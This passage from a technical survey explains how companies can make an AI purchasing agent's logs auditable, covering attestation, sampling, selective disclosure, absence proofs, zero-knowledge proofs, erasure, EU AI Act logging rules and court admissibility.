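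The client software must also refuse a call when it gets no decision, but by default it lets the call run and saves a local note that there was no decision. In 17,810 calls through the client software, some of them during crashes, no call ran without a recorded approval when the company's policy was to block calls that got no decision. The default setting also accounted for every call, though it produced 65 duplicate records when Oathpost was slow.

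Saving the record took up about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer could make a median of 58.5 decisions a second while keeping 99% of delays below half a second. At that rate, the purchasing agent's 5,000 attempts for the whole day would take less than a minute and a half. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, did not test power failures, and assumed that the operator was honest and that nothing could bypass Oathpost.

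### Attested gateways

An auditor also needs to know that the company ran the approved gateway and not a version that skips certain suppliers. The company can provide evidence of this by running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that the operating system cannot read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there, a process called remote attestation. Like the security-chip reports in the previous section, this process uses a nonce. The processor hashes the program and its settings at startup, then signs this hash and the nonce with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with that of the published program.

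If the hashes match, the auditor has good evidence that the machine started the approved program on genuine hardware. But the attestation does not cover software outside the protected area. For example, Bicakci's design for evaluating grant applications cleans up each document before it enters that area, so this step is not attested. Similarly, a program in front of the purchasing gateway could send some orders by another route.

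*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a program that runs an agent inside such an environment, controls the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and attaches a signed attestation to each response. The attestation includes a hash of the user's input and the response. For the purchasing agent, it would also need to cover the order records, because a correct final response does not show which tools the agent used.

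Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the Agent Flight Recorder does not aim for completeness, and its linked epochs cannot reveal an event the recorder never received. They propose an attested gateway as future work and have not measured one. Even with a gateway, someone might steal an attestation key or find a route outside the protected area. The company could close the most obvious route by storing the suppliers' ordering passwords only inside the gateway, so that no other program could log in, but an employee could still place an order by phone.

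### Estimating what no log recorded

Sometimes several programs place orders and no single gateway handles all the orders. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the logs miss actions independently of each other.

Suppose the company's log and a bank's list of payments have 4,400 purchases in common. Another 110 appear only in the company's log and 88 only in the bank's list. The estimated number missing from both is

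110 × 88 / 4,400 = 2.2

The two sources show 4,598 purchases between them, so the estimated total is about 4,600. This does not identify the missing two.

Theodoro tested the method by replaying recorded agent sessions while repeatedly stopping the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8% of the actions were missing from every log. The true total fell within the estimate's 95% range in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs, mostly because of timing problems on the laptop. If those 23 count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the 90% target set in advance.

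This success depended on an independent source, a snapshot of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, because both logs lost data during the same interruptions.

In other tests, capture-recapture failed with no warning in the result. When Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final snapshot could not show, the method's range contained the true total in only 18.7% of trials. A numbered log did better because gaps in the numbers revealed the losses directly. But when 5% of actions bypassed the numbered log, its range almost never contained the true total, while the capture-recapture range did in 92.6% of trials.

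Capture-recapture suits accidental losses. If a company deletes the records of its most expensive purchases, the missing records are not a random sample, and the estimate can be wrong even if it looks precise.

### When a search leaves out matching records

A record can be in a transparency log and still be missing from the search results. An inclusion proof shows only that a particular record is in the log, not that the log's operator returned every record that matches the query. In Figuera's example, a log holds 20 matching records but returns 10. Those 10 pass every check, and nothing about them shows that the others exist.

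The operator may leave records out deliberately, but records can also seem to be missing for innocent reasons. The search index may be incomplete even though the tree is complete. Rekor, for instance, does not index every field, so a search by Sello's token hash may need extra software. The owner may also have searched one log when some of the records were in another.

Figuera describes three remedies:

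| Remedy | What it adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The log signs a statement that the results are complete up to a given tree size | evidence against the operator if another matching record turns up | the statement may be false, and someone has to find the missing record |
| The auditor downloads the whole log and searches it | no need to trust the operator's search | large downloads |
| Services submit each record to several independent logs | one dishonest log cannot hide a record alone | all the logs could omit it, or the auditor could miss one |

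Downloading the whole log gives the strongest result if the auditor recomputes the root and compares it with a copy that independent witnesses have signed. Otherwise, the operator could supply a shorter log with its own valid root. Sello's first version offers none of these remedies and only helps owners find records.

An auditor can easily download the purchasing company's own tree in full, rebuild the anchored root from the stored leaf hashes, and confirm that the list has no gaps. But the auditor needs the records themselves to search for orders from one supplier, because a hash does not show which supplier it belongs to.

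## Disclosing part of the records

The purchasing company has committed to 10,000 records from 16 November, and the supplier has disputed three purchases. The company can use three inclusion proofs to show that three outcome records are under the anchored root, without disclosing the other 9,997. But the proofs don't show whether any of the other records contradict these three. Suppose record 2,870 is for an order at €400, and record 4,000 shows that the agent replaced it with one at €480. If the company hands over only record 2,870, the supplier gets a genuine record but is left thinking that the €400 order stood.

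Disclosure completeness means that the operator has disclosed every committed record relevant to the question. It matters more for some claims than for others. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that one authentic record of an action can refute a claim if the verifier also has a complete log of the permissions granted. For example, the record of a single €560 order and the full list of approvals could refute the claim that a manager approved every order above €450. To support that claim, the company would need to disclose records that would reveal any violation, which a selection of three records cannot do.

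A company can present a consistent subset of its records even with the attempt-outcome rule and external anchoring in Yamakawa's draft. Yamakawa claims that the two together make this infeasible, but three attempts and their three outcomes satisfy the rule, and all six records have valid inclusion proofs. If the company signed the record count with the root, the supplier can tell that it received six of the 10,000 records, but not whether the other 9,994 matter.

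### Choosing how much to show

| What the company discloses | What the verifier can conclude | What leaks | Cost for one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root only | the company had fixed some set of records by the anchor's date | the record count, if signed with the root | 32 bytes |
| Chosen records | these records are unchanged | their content, times and positions | about 1 KB each, with proof |
| Chosen records with hidden fields | the visible fields are unchanged | visible values, times and positions | slightly more, for salts and hashes |
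| Metadata of all records | the chain is unbroken and every recorded attempt has an outcome | the volume and rhythm of the business | a few megabytes |
| Random sample of 300 | large numbers of bad records are unlikely | the content of 300 records, mostly about other suppliers | about 310 KB |
| Zero-knowledge proof | a stated property holds for every committed record | the answer, and usually the count | heavy computation for the company |
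| Everything, under confidentiality | anything the records can answer | everything, to one auditor | 6 MB and the auditor's time |

The company has good reasons to withhold most records. The records contain employees' names and the prices it pays the supplier's competitors. They would also reveal that only orders above €450 go to a manager, so the supplier could start quoting €449. Bicakci makes a similar argument about AI-assisted grant evaluation, where applicants who knew the scoring rubric could write for the model instead of improving their research.

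The supplier has good reasons to want more records than the company chooses to disclose. It doesn't know which records exist, so it can't ask for the one that would hurt the company, and the company has a financial interest in which ones it discloses. Some problems also show up only across many records, for example if the company regularly pays less than its agent agreed to.

An independent auditor can often satisfy both sides by reading all the records under a duty of confidentiality, while the supplier receives only those about its own orders. This is the best option when the sum in dispute justifies the auditor's fee and both sides accept the same auditor. Otherwise, the company has to hide parts of the records or prove facts about them without showing them.

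### Hiding fields behind salted hashes

Suppose the company wants to show the price in record 4,000 but hide who approved it. The software has to prepare for this when it writes the record, by hashing each field separately with a random value called a salt:

```
price:     H(["9f3c…", "price_eur", "480.00"])     = 51ab…
approver:  H(["c07e…", "approver", "manager-07"])  = e8d2…
```

The signed record contains only the hashes. To disclose the price, the company gives the supplier the first salt, the field's name and its value. The supplier recomputes the hash 51ab… and finds it in the signed record, but sees only the hash e8d2… for the approver. Including the field's name in the hash stops the company from presenting a delivery charge as the price. The record should also list the names of the hidden fields, because a price of €480 means something different if a hidden field gives the quantity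 as ten.

Without the salt, an outsider could find the price by hashing all 100,000 prices from €0.00 to €999.99, which would take a laptop a fraction of a second. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing the fine-tuning of language models, draws a new 32-byte salt for every recorded step.

Yamakawa instead prescribes one salt for each tenant (a customer of the recording service) and recommends changing it every year. If the software applies that salt to every field, equal values have equal hashes, so a verifier could tell that the same unnamed manager approved 200 orders. To prove one price, the company would have to reveal the salt, and the supplier could then guess all the other prices. A separate salt for each field avoids both problems.

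A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation. Yamakawa's draft requires one, HMAC-SHA-256, for guessable fields such as lawyers' registration numbers, because an attacker who stole the salt could test every possible number against a plain hash. But the draft uses the same salt as the key, so the attacker could test every number against the keyed hash too. Keyed hashes are useful for matching values across records without storing thousands of salts, but they hide guessable values only while the key stays secret.

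*Mandato* replaces sensitive arguments of a tool call with hashes, so that the operator can disclose the arguments later without filling the log with personal data. Its description of these hashes doesn't mention a salt, which a short argument such as a price would need.

A verifier may also want to know how much the company has hidden. Doğru proposes a signed statement for each disclosure that lists the kinds of values the gateway masked, removed, shortened or replaced with tokens, and how many of each, but not the values themselves. The statement is only the signer's claim that the gateway made these changes, and it covers only the kinds of data that the policy names. If the policy has no category for bank details, the statement won't mention them.

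Doğru also warns that a client can learn a masked value by asking questions about it. If the gateway answers whether order 88213 cost more than a given amount, 17 such questions are enough to find its price among the 100,000 possible prices.

### One key per record

The company can also encrypt every record's content and hand over keys for the ones it wants to disclose. In the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive these keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function for making keys from other keys:

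```
epoch key:   K_t     = HKDF(master secret, epoch number)
record key:  k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, record identifier)
```

To check three disputed records, the auditor gets the key for each one, decrypts its content, and compares the content's hash with the hash in the committed record. HKDF is one-way, so the three keys don't reveal the epoch key or any other record key.

If a court orders the company to surrender an epoch key, however, the recipient can derive the key to every record in that epoch. An epoch held 100 records in the paper's main tests, but the company's daily epoch holds 10,000. With the master secret, the recipient could open every epoch. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore claim selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates, not when it is compelled. The company could instead use an independent random key for each record, which would take 320 KB of storage a day.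 No single key would then open the whole day's records, although a court could still demand all the keys.

The committed record in this design contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so that hash needs a salt too. Otherwise an auditor could find short contents by hashing guesses, despite the encryption.

### What counts, times and positions reveal

Even when the content is hidden, the rest of a record can reveal a lot. The Flight Recorder leaves the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable. Yamakawa considers some leakage through times, event types and counts unavoidable in any audit trail.

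Suppose the supplier receives record 4,000, written at 10:42, and record 4,600, written at 11:42. The supplier needs these positions to check the inclusion proofs, but it can also work out from them that the company wrote 600 records in that hour. If each purchase takes two records, that is about 300 purchases. The signed count gives the total for the day, and a few small packs over several months would show whether the company's business was growing.

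The company could hide its volume by adding dummy records until every day had the same total. But an auditor would need a reliable way to tell dummies from purchases, and the total would no longer help anyone detect missing records.

Public logs expose patterns of activity to everyone. Sello encrypts the content of its records, but each log entry shows which service signed it and the hash of the agent's token. An outsider can group the entries by this hash and see, for example, that one unnamed customer buys from two particular suppliers, and how often. Figuera requires tokens with at least 128 bits of unpredictable data so that outsiders can't guess a token and look up its entries.

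### Drawing a random sample

An auditor who can't read all 10,000 records can test some of them. The steps have to happen in this order:

1. The company anchors the root and the record count.
2. The auditor or a public source then produces a random number.
3. A formula agreed beforehand turns that number into 300 record positions.
4. The company hands over those records with their inclusion proofs.
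5. The auditor compares each record with outside evidence and counts every refused, lost or unreadable record as a failure.

If the company knew which 300 records would be sampled before it fixed the root, it could correct those and leave the rest. If the root alone determined the sample, the company could keep changing a trivial detail in one record and rebuilding the tree until the sample missed every bad record. With 100 bad records, about one attempt in 21 would succeed, and each attempt takes about 14 milliseconds.

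The rules also need to penalize the company for withholding a sampled record as confidential. Otherwise, it would withhold the records that reflect badly on it. If a record really is too sensitive for the auditor, the two sides can agree on someone else to read it.

The random number should come from a source that neither side controls. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a randomness beacon, a network whose members jointly publish a new random value every few seconds. The data holder registers its commitment with several independent servers, and the value published two rounds later determines the sample. The servers return signed receipts, so anyone can check that the holder disclosed the sampled items.

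The servers also check that the draw uses the name the parties agreed on. Without this check, the company could draw 20 samples under different names and show only the most flattering one. According to Karamuk and colleagues, the selection is unbiased as long as enough of the beacon's members and at least one required server are honest.

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a design for a shared AI computing network, applies a separate test to each record instead of drawing a fixed number. It selects a record if

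int(H(tag ‖ H(record) ‖ random value)) / 2^256 < p

where the tag is a fixed label and p is the published audit rate. The network releases the random value only after the deadline for logging records. With p = 0.03, the rule selects about 300 of 10,000 records, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

How many bad records can such a sample miss? *Learning-Driven Adaptive Audit Scheduling* (2026) gives the exact probability of finding at least one, where n is the number of records, c the number of bad ones and s the size of the sample:

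P = 1 − C(n − c, s) / C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s records from n. For the day's 10,000 records, this gives:

| Bad records | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 50 | 78% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling therefore works well for finding widespread faults but often misses rare ones. If only one record is bad, the auditor would have to read 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it. The supplier should request the records of its three disputed purchases by order number and use the sample only to judge whether the problem is common.

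These probabilities assume that the auditor recognises every bad record they examine. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* therefore separates an auditor's detection rate from the rate of false alarms. If the auditor recognised only 80% of bad records, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 bad records would fall from 95% to 91%. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of 300 honest records would produce about three false accusations.

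The company can weaken a sample by adding harmless records. If it put 90,000 routine status messages into the tree, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including any of the 100 bad records. The auditor can respond by sampling only orders, or only orders above €450. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers audits of AI training and inference, likewise suggests aiming checks at the places most likely to be attacked. But if the company labels the records, it could label a bad order as a status message.

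*Trusting What You Cannot See* also argues that the chance of being caught in one check understates how much the check deters, because being caught even once permanently destroys trust. This argument is more convincing for a company that depends on its suppliers for years than for one about to close.

### Proving that no record exists

The supplier may want to know whether the company has any record of order 88214. An ordinary tree lists records in the order they were written, so the company can't prove that a record is absent without disclosing the whole list. It can avoid that disclosure by using a second tree as an index.

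*A BUD You Can Count On* (2026), which concerns proofs about blockchain data, sorts the entries by key before building the tree. If the purchasing company sorted its orders by number, it could show that orders 88213 and 88219 are in neighbouring positions. Order 88214 would have to lie between them, so the index doesn't contain it. For 4,600 orders, the two inclusion proofs take at most 832 bytes. The root must also commit to the size and shape of the tree so the verifier can tell that the positions are neighbours.

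Sorting also lets the company prove that it has disclosed all of one supplier's records. If it sorts the records by supplier and then by time, each supplier's records are grouped together. The company discloses the whole group and the entries immediately before and after it, which belong to other suppliers and reveal their names. Hashing the names helps little, because an outsider can guess them.

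But two neighbouring entries don't prove that the rest of the tree is sorted. A dishonest company could put order 88214 somewhere else in the index and still show a gap where it should be. On the blockchain in *A BUD You Can Count On*, every honest validator independently works out the same list. The purchasing company has no validators, so an auditor would have to check the sorting.

A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by giving every possible key a fixed place. *Wrapless* (2025), a lending protocol for Bitcoin, explains the construction. Every leaf starts with the same default value, and the bits of a key determine the path to its leaf. Here is a tree with three-bit keys, in which only 010 and 111 have entries, a and b. D0 is the hash of an empty leaf, and D1 = H(D0 ‖ D0). To prove that 011 is empty, the company supplies H(a), D1 and N1, the node over the right half of the tree. The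 verifier calculates:

```
N01  = H(H(a) ‖ D0)      # 010 is full, 011 is empty
N0   = H(D1 ‖ N01)       # 000 and 001 are empty
root = H(N0 ‖ N1)
```

If the result equals the published root, there is no entry under 011. An entry for that key anywhere else in the tree would not count.

With 256-bit keys, the tree has 2^256 leaves, but the software stores only the occupied parts because all empty subtrees of the same height have the same hash. A full proof has 256 hashes, or 8 KB. Hashing the order numbers spreads the 4,600 orders evenly across the tree, so typically only about 13 of the hashes in a proof differ from those of empty subtrees. The company can leave out the rest, which reduces the proof to less than half a kilobyte.

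*vCause* (2026) uses two levels of trees to search computer audit logs. The first level is sorted by entity, such as a program or file, and the second indexes the times of each entity's events. It can prove either that an entity is absent or that it has no events in a given period. With a similar index, the purchasing company could prove that it has records about a supplier but none after 10:42.

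An absence proof covers only what is in the index, so *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) limits its proofs of absence to a particular ledger and to declared boundaries on what the system observes. A proof that order 88214 is absent would still pass if the gateway had never recorded the order, or if the company had filed it under another number or left it out of the index. An auditor can rule out misfiling and omission from the index by comparing the index with the main tree.

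*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) states the goal from the user's side, for AI services that pass users' data to others and must record a declaration before each transfer. When a user asks for these declarations, a successful answer must include every declaration committed for that user before the request began. The user must also be able to check that the answer comes from the log the service writes to, because a complete answer from a different log would still hide the transfers. The guarantee doesn't cover a service that refuses to answer.

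### Zero-knowledge proofs over all the records

The company could use a zero-knowledge proof to answer a question about all 10,000 records without revealing any of them. It would run a program that reads every record, rebuilds the root, and checks that each order above €450 has a manager's approval. The proof would show the supplier that the program had read the records under the published root and had returned "yes". The supplier would learn the root, the rule and the answer.

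Developers can write the rule as a set of equations, called constraints, or use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves that an ordinary program ran. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) describes how such a machine works. A compiler turns the source code into a binary that the machine can run. As the program runs, the machine records every instruction and memory access in a trace, which a prover turns into a proof. The verifier checks the proof against the public inputs, the outputs and an identifier of the binary, without rerunning the program.

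Researchers have built several related systems, though none for a complete log of this size. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (Jing and Qi, 2025) proves how many messages of each type an agent exchanged. *Prezta* (2026) proves that an access decision follows from a policy. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) covers business processes such as calculating a carbon footprint, and *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) covers rules for cryptocurrency payments.

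| Work | Amount proved | Cost of proving | Proof size or time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and Qi | up to 512 messages of 64 bytes | reported as under 4.14% of communication cost for 8 messages | checking time stays roughly constant |
| *Prezta* | one access decision | about 2 seconds of preparation per policy, plus proving | 238 to 250 KB, about 15 milliseconds |
| *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* | up to 30 business activities | 99.6% of the running time | 0.04 to 0.73 seconds |
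| *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* | one payment | 1.05 to 1.41 seconds | about 800 bytes |

In the payment study, comparing an amount with a limit took 68 constraints and no measurable time. Proving that a party was not on a blacklist took 10,923 constraints and 359 milliseconds, mostly for hashing along two Merkle paths. For the purchasing company, rebuilding the tree is therefore harder than checking the rule. The company's records come to about 6 MB, nearly 200 times as much data as in the largest test by Jing and Qi.

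Jing and Qi, like the payment study, use Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, because SHA-256 needs many more constraints. The company could build a second tree with Poseidon, but somebody would have to confirm that both trees contain the same records.

The system by Jing and Qi is the closest to agent records. They report 4.14% both as the limit for the whole overhead and as the share for checking alone, so it is unclear which one the figure measures. The auditor receives an unsalted hash of every message, so it could recover short messages by guessing. The proof shows that the counts match the messages behind those hashes. To check whether the agents really exchanged those messages, the auditor would have to compare one agent's hashes with the other's.

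*CoSMeTIC* (Shahid, Ramanan and colleagues, 2026) combines zero-knowledge proofs with sparse Merkle trees for clinical research. Each node combines the results below it, so the top of the tree contains a statistic for the whole study. A participant can get a proof that the calculation did or did not include their data, and a secret salt ties the data to that participant. Shahid and colleagues tested the system on simulated Huntington's disease data and on published HIV measurements. A purchasing company could use the same idea to prove its total spending, and each supplier could check that the total included its own orders.

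A valid proof can still mislead, for several reasons:

- **False records.** *VerfGraph* (2026), a system for proving the results of database queries, guarantees a correct answer only for the data its owner committed. If the gateway wrote €400 for a €480 order, the company could prove that no order exceeded €450.
- **A wrong program.** The proof covers the binary. As *Proving the Wrong Program* warns, a compiler error could produce a binary that skips the approval check.
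- **Loose constraints.** *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes programming errors that leave out necessary constraints, which can let a false statement pass.
- **A dishonest setup.** Some systems, including the one by Jing and Qi, need starting parameters from a trusted authority. Anyone who kept the secret numbers behind those parameters could forge proofs.

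The supplier also has to read the rule, since proving compliance with a rule that accepts an empty approval field shows very little. The proof would cover the records but not the model that made the decisions. Bicakci considers proofs of a large language model's calculations still too computationally demanding for routine use.

### Erasing content by destroying its key

The company may have to erase a former manager's name from its records, but removing a record would break the chain and change the root. Instead, the software can encrypt personal details when it writes the record and destroy the key when those details must be erased. Yamakawa recommends a separate key for each person. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) describes deleting the content and leaving its hash in place, so the chain still verifies. Neither approach guarantees compliance with data protection law.

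If the record contains a salted hash of the name, the company has to destroy the salt too. Anyone who had the salt could use it to hash a list of former managers and look for a match.

Derived keys make erasure harder. In the Flight Recorder, deleting the key to record 4,000 doesn't make the record unreadable while the epoch key exists, because the software can derive the same record key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the operator to destroy or re-encrypt the epoch key. To keep the other 9,999 records readable, the company would first have to store their keys separately. It would also have to replace the master secret, which can regenerate the epoch key.

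Other copies of the content can survive. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) planted 35 secrets in an AI agent's memory and then deleted them in the ordinary way. All 35 were still in unused parts of the database file. An attacker could also identify 26 of them from the numerical vectors that the memory used for searching. An agent may also have summarized the deleted text, and the company has to find and erase those summaries separately.

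A verifier can't easily confirm that the content is gone. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) notes that a database that returns no records may have deleted or merely hidden them. The paper proposes a signed statement that the operator has destroyed the key. The signature identifies who made the statement, but it can't rule out another copy of the key in a backup.

Yamakawa also defines an intermediate stage, in which the operator deletes the original content but an independent custodian keeps a key to encrypted backups. Both the custodian and the party requesting recovery must approve it. Once the content cannot be recovered, an operator facing a disclosure order must supply proof of an unbroken chain, a log of when and why it deleted the content, and a certificate that no order to preserve the evidence applied at the time.

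After the encryption key is gone, the supplier can still check that record 4,000 existed by the anchor's date, that it was signed with the right key and that the chain is intact. It can also read any times, event types and counts that the company never encrypted. It can no longer get the hidden details from the company, but if it received the price and its salt in November and kept them, it can prove that the record contained a price of €480.

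## Meeting legal duties and keeping packs checkable for years

If the supplier disputes the €480 order again in 2034, the evidence must still exist, and people must still trust its signatures and hashes. Laws determine how long the company must keep some records and when it must delete personal data. The company must also replace old cryptographic protection before it fails, which can happen even if nobody touches the stored pack.

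### What the EU AI Act asks of logs

The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, already regulated by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. Others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so a company whose agent screened job applicants would have logging duties. An agent that buys industrial parts doesn't appear to belong to either group, so the company using it would probably have no logging duty under the Act.

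The European Commission's *Article 12*, the record-keeping rule, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, monitor it after sale and supervise its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

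Two other articles set how long logs must be kept. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains the rule for deployers, which use a system in their work. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

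None of these articles requires a signature, a hash, a Merkle tree or an evidence pack. An ordinary log file can satisfy them if it records the relevant events. Article 12 does not require provable completeness and integrity, although *Mandato* calls this the decisive property for the article. Beshane does not claim that his prototype complies with the law, and he notes that logging alone does not satisfy the Act's separate duty of human oversight.

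Software vendors may nonetheless present packs as legal compliance. Bernstein's *Regulator-mapped compliance packs*, the documentation of a software tool, describes a "retention pack" that contains signed log entries, their number, any gaps, and the chain's hashes at both ends of the period. The documentation links this pack to Article 12(3), which covers biometric identification, although the six-month rules are in Articles 19 and 26. The documentation also claims that the pack proves nobody has shortened or rewritten the log. The checking program recomputes the hashes and the count only from entries in the pack, so it can't detect whether an operator deleted entries and rebuilt the chain.

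### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation (on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website) took effect on 27 July and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change Articles 12, 19 or 26 themselves.

| System | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
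| Product, or safety part of one, covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market before the relevant date | only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The European Commission may also relax particular requirements, including those on logs, for products whose own sector rules give at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements.

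Six months is short for a commercial dispute. A company that deleted a log entry from 16 November 2026 as soon as this minimum allowed would no longer have it by mid-May 2027. The Act also has a ten-year rule for keeping documents. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping*, this rule covers the provider's technical and quality documentation, decisions by the bodies that assess products, and the declaration of conformity, but not logs.

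Yamakawa proposes longer periods for the upper two conformance levels in his expired draft:

| Level | Records | Anchor records | Evidence packs | Keys, after last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 6 months | not applicable | on demand | 1 year |
| Silver | 2 years | 5 years | 2 years | 3 years |
| Gold | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years | 7 years |

A company that keeps a pack longer than the table requires has to extend the other retention periods too. Suppose the purchasing company keeps its November 2026 pack for ten years but follows the Gold schedule for keys. It could then delete its file on the key `gateway-2026-11` at the end of November 2033. The pack would still contain a copy of the public key, but for the last three of the ten years the company could not show from its own files that the key had belonged to it.

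### How a court would receive a pack

A record is authentic if it is what the company claims it is, for instance record 4,000 as the gateway wrote it on 16 November. An authentic record can still be false, like the one in which the gateway wrote €400 for a €480 order. A record is admissible if a court may consider it, and its weight is how far it persuades the court. A judge could admit the company's pack, accept that nobody has altered it, and still believe the supplier's order confirmation instead.

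In the EU, the eIDAS Regulation governs electronic signatures, timestamps and similar services. Under its Article 41, a court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or lacks qualified status. A qualified timestamp comes from a provider that a national authority supervises and has approved for this service. Courts must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the timestamped data has not changed. The other side needs evidence to disprove this.

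A 2024 amendment added similar rules for electronic ledgers, which are ordered sequences of records protected against change. Courts presume that the entries in a qualified ledger are intact and in the right order. Qualified trust service providers must create and manage such a ledger, so an open blockchain like Ethereum does not meet the definition. A company can still submit a root anchored there as evidence, but without the presumption.

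In US federal courts, a party normally has to show that a document is authentic before the court admits it. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence let the party do this with a qualified person's written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system that produces accurate results. For example, an engineer might certify how the purchasing gateway works and why its output is reliable. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, so a technician might certify that the copy in the pack has the same hash as the original on the company's server.

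Either certificate has to come from a person, so the pack's digital signature cannot replace it. Before trial, the company must also give the supplier written notice and a fair chance to inspect the records and the certificate.

| Instrument | What it helps to establish | What the supplier can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified timestamp | the date, and that the timestamped data is unchanged | whether the record was true when the gateway wrote it |
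| Qualified electronic ledger | the order and integrity of the entries | whether the company entered everything |
| Rule 902(13) certificate | that the record came from an accurate system | whether the system worked correctly for this order |
| Rule 902(14) certificate | that the copy matches the original | whether the original was true or complete |

A US court may still exclude an authentic record as hearsay. If a manager typed a note that the supplier had agreed to €400, the note is a person's statement made outside court, so the hearsay rule may apply. The rule has an exception for records that a business routinely makes at the time of the event, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. The gateway's daily records fit that exception better than a summary the company wrote for the lawsuit.

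### Mandato's use of qualified timestamps

*Mandato* shows how an agent's records could get the benefit of the eIDAS presumption. In this design, the company first signs a mandate, which is a document that lists the tools an agent may use and the limits on each. For the purchasing agent, it might allow orders up to €450 automatically and require a person to confirm anything above that. The €480 order would then go through these steps:

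1. A proxy, a program between the agent and the ordering system, intercepts the order and compares it with the mandate.
2. Because the price is above €450, the proxy holds the order and shows the manager both the order and the clause that requires approval.
3. The proxy adds the decision to a hash chain, with a reference to the exact version of the mandate.
4. At intervals, the software computes a Merkle root over a batch of decisions, seals it and has it timestamped.
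5. If the dispute goes to court, a separate service issues a sealed extract of the log.

The basic version uses ordinary timestamps in step 4. Qualified timestamps are a target, and the company would only need to buy an existing service to add them. The service in step 5 depends on a partnership that is still under discussion. The whole system is under construction, and the paper contains a plan for measurements but no results.

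The presumption would formally cover the root, which is the data that the provider timestamped. To connect the €480 record to that root, the company would still need the inclusion proof and probably an expert to explain it. The paper acknowledges that the company could also suppress a decision before the next root. The paper treats the mandate as a legal act of delegation, like a power of attorney, but concedes that this reading is not settled law.

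A manager can also approve a blocked order afterwards. The software then adds a new record and leaves the old one unchanged, so a court could see that the approval came late.

### Erasure rights and legal holds

The company can't keep everything indefinitely. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. Even without a request, the GDPR also forbids keeping data that identifies someone for longer than its purpose requires. The AI Act leaves these rules in place, and its six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a baseline for retention schedules.

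Article 17(3) of the GDPR makes exceptions to the right to erasure for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to bring or defend a legal claim. Yamakawa suggests that audit records may fall under these exceptions but leaves the decision to lawyers in each country.

Suppose the manager who approved the €480 order leaves and asks the company in March 2028 to erase her name. The answer could differ from record to record:

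| Where her name appears | Possible reason to keep it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The disputed €480 order | the supplier's claim | keep it until the dispute ends |
| Orders that national tax law requires the company to document | a legal obligation, if it extends to her name | keep it for the period in that law |
| Her other approvals | probably none | erase it |

The exceptions cover only necessary data, so three disputed orders don't justify keeping the names in all 10,000 records. If the company encrypted each person's details separately, it can destroy the relevant keys without breaking the chain. It also has to tell anyone who received the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An auditor with a full pack may therefore have to delete the names too.

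Yamakawa's draft gives five possible reasons for a legal hold (an order not to delete evidence): a court order, a regulator's investigation, a lawsuit the company can reasonably expect, an inquiry by a professional body, and disciplinary proceedings. In this case, the company should have started a hold in December 2026, when the supplier disputed the orders.

When a company places a legal hold, the software adds a record of the hold's identifier, reason, scope and start time, and who ordered it. It then blocks deletion within that scope until someone records the hold's release. Packs made while the hold is in force must list it. A hold can't recover records the company has already deleted, so the company needs to start one as soon as it expects a dispute.

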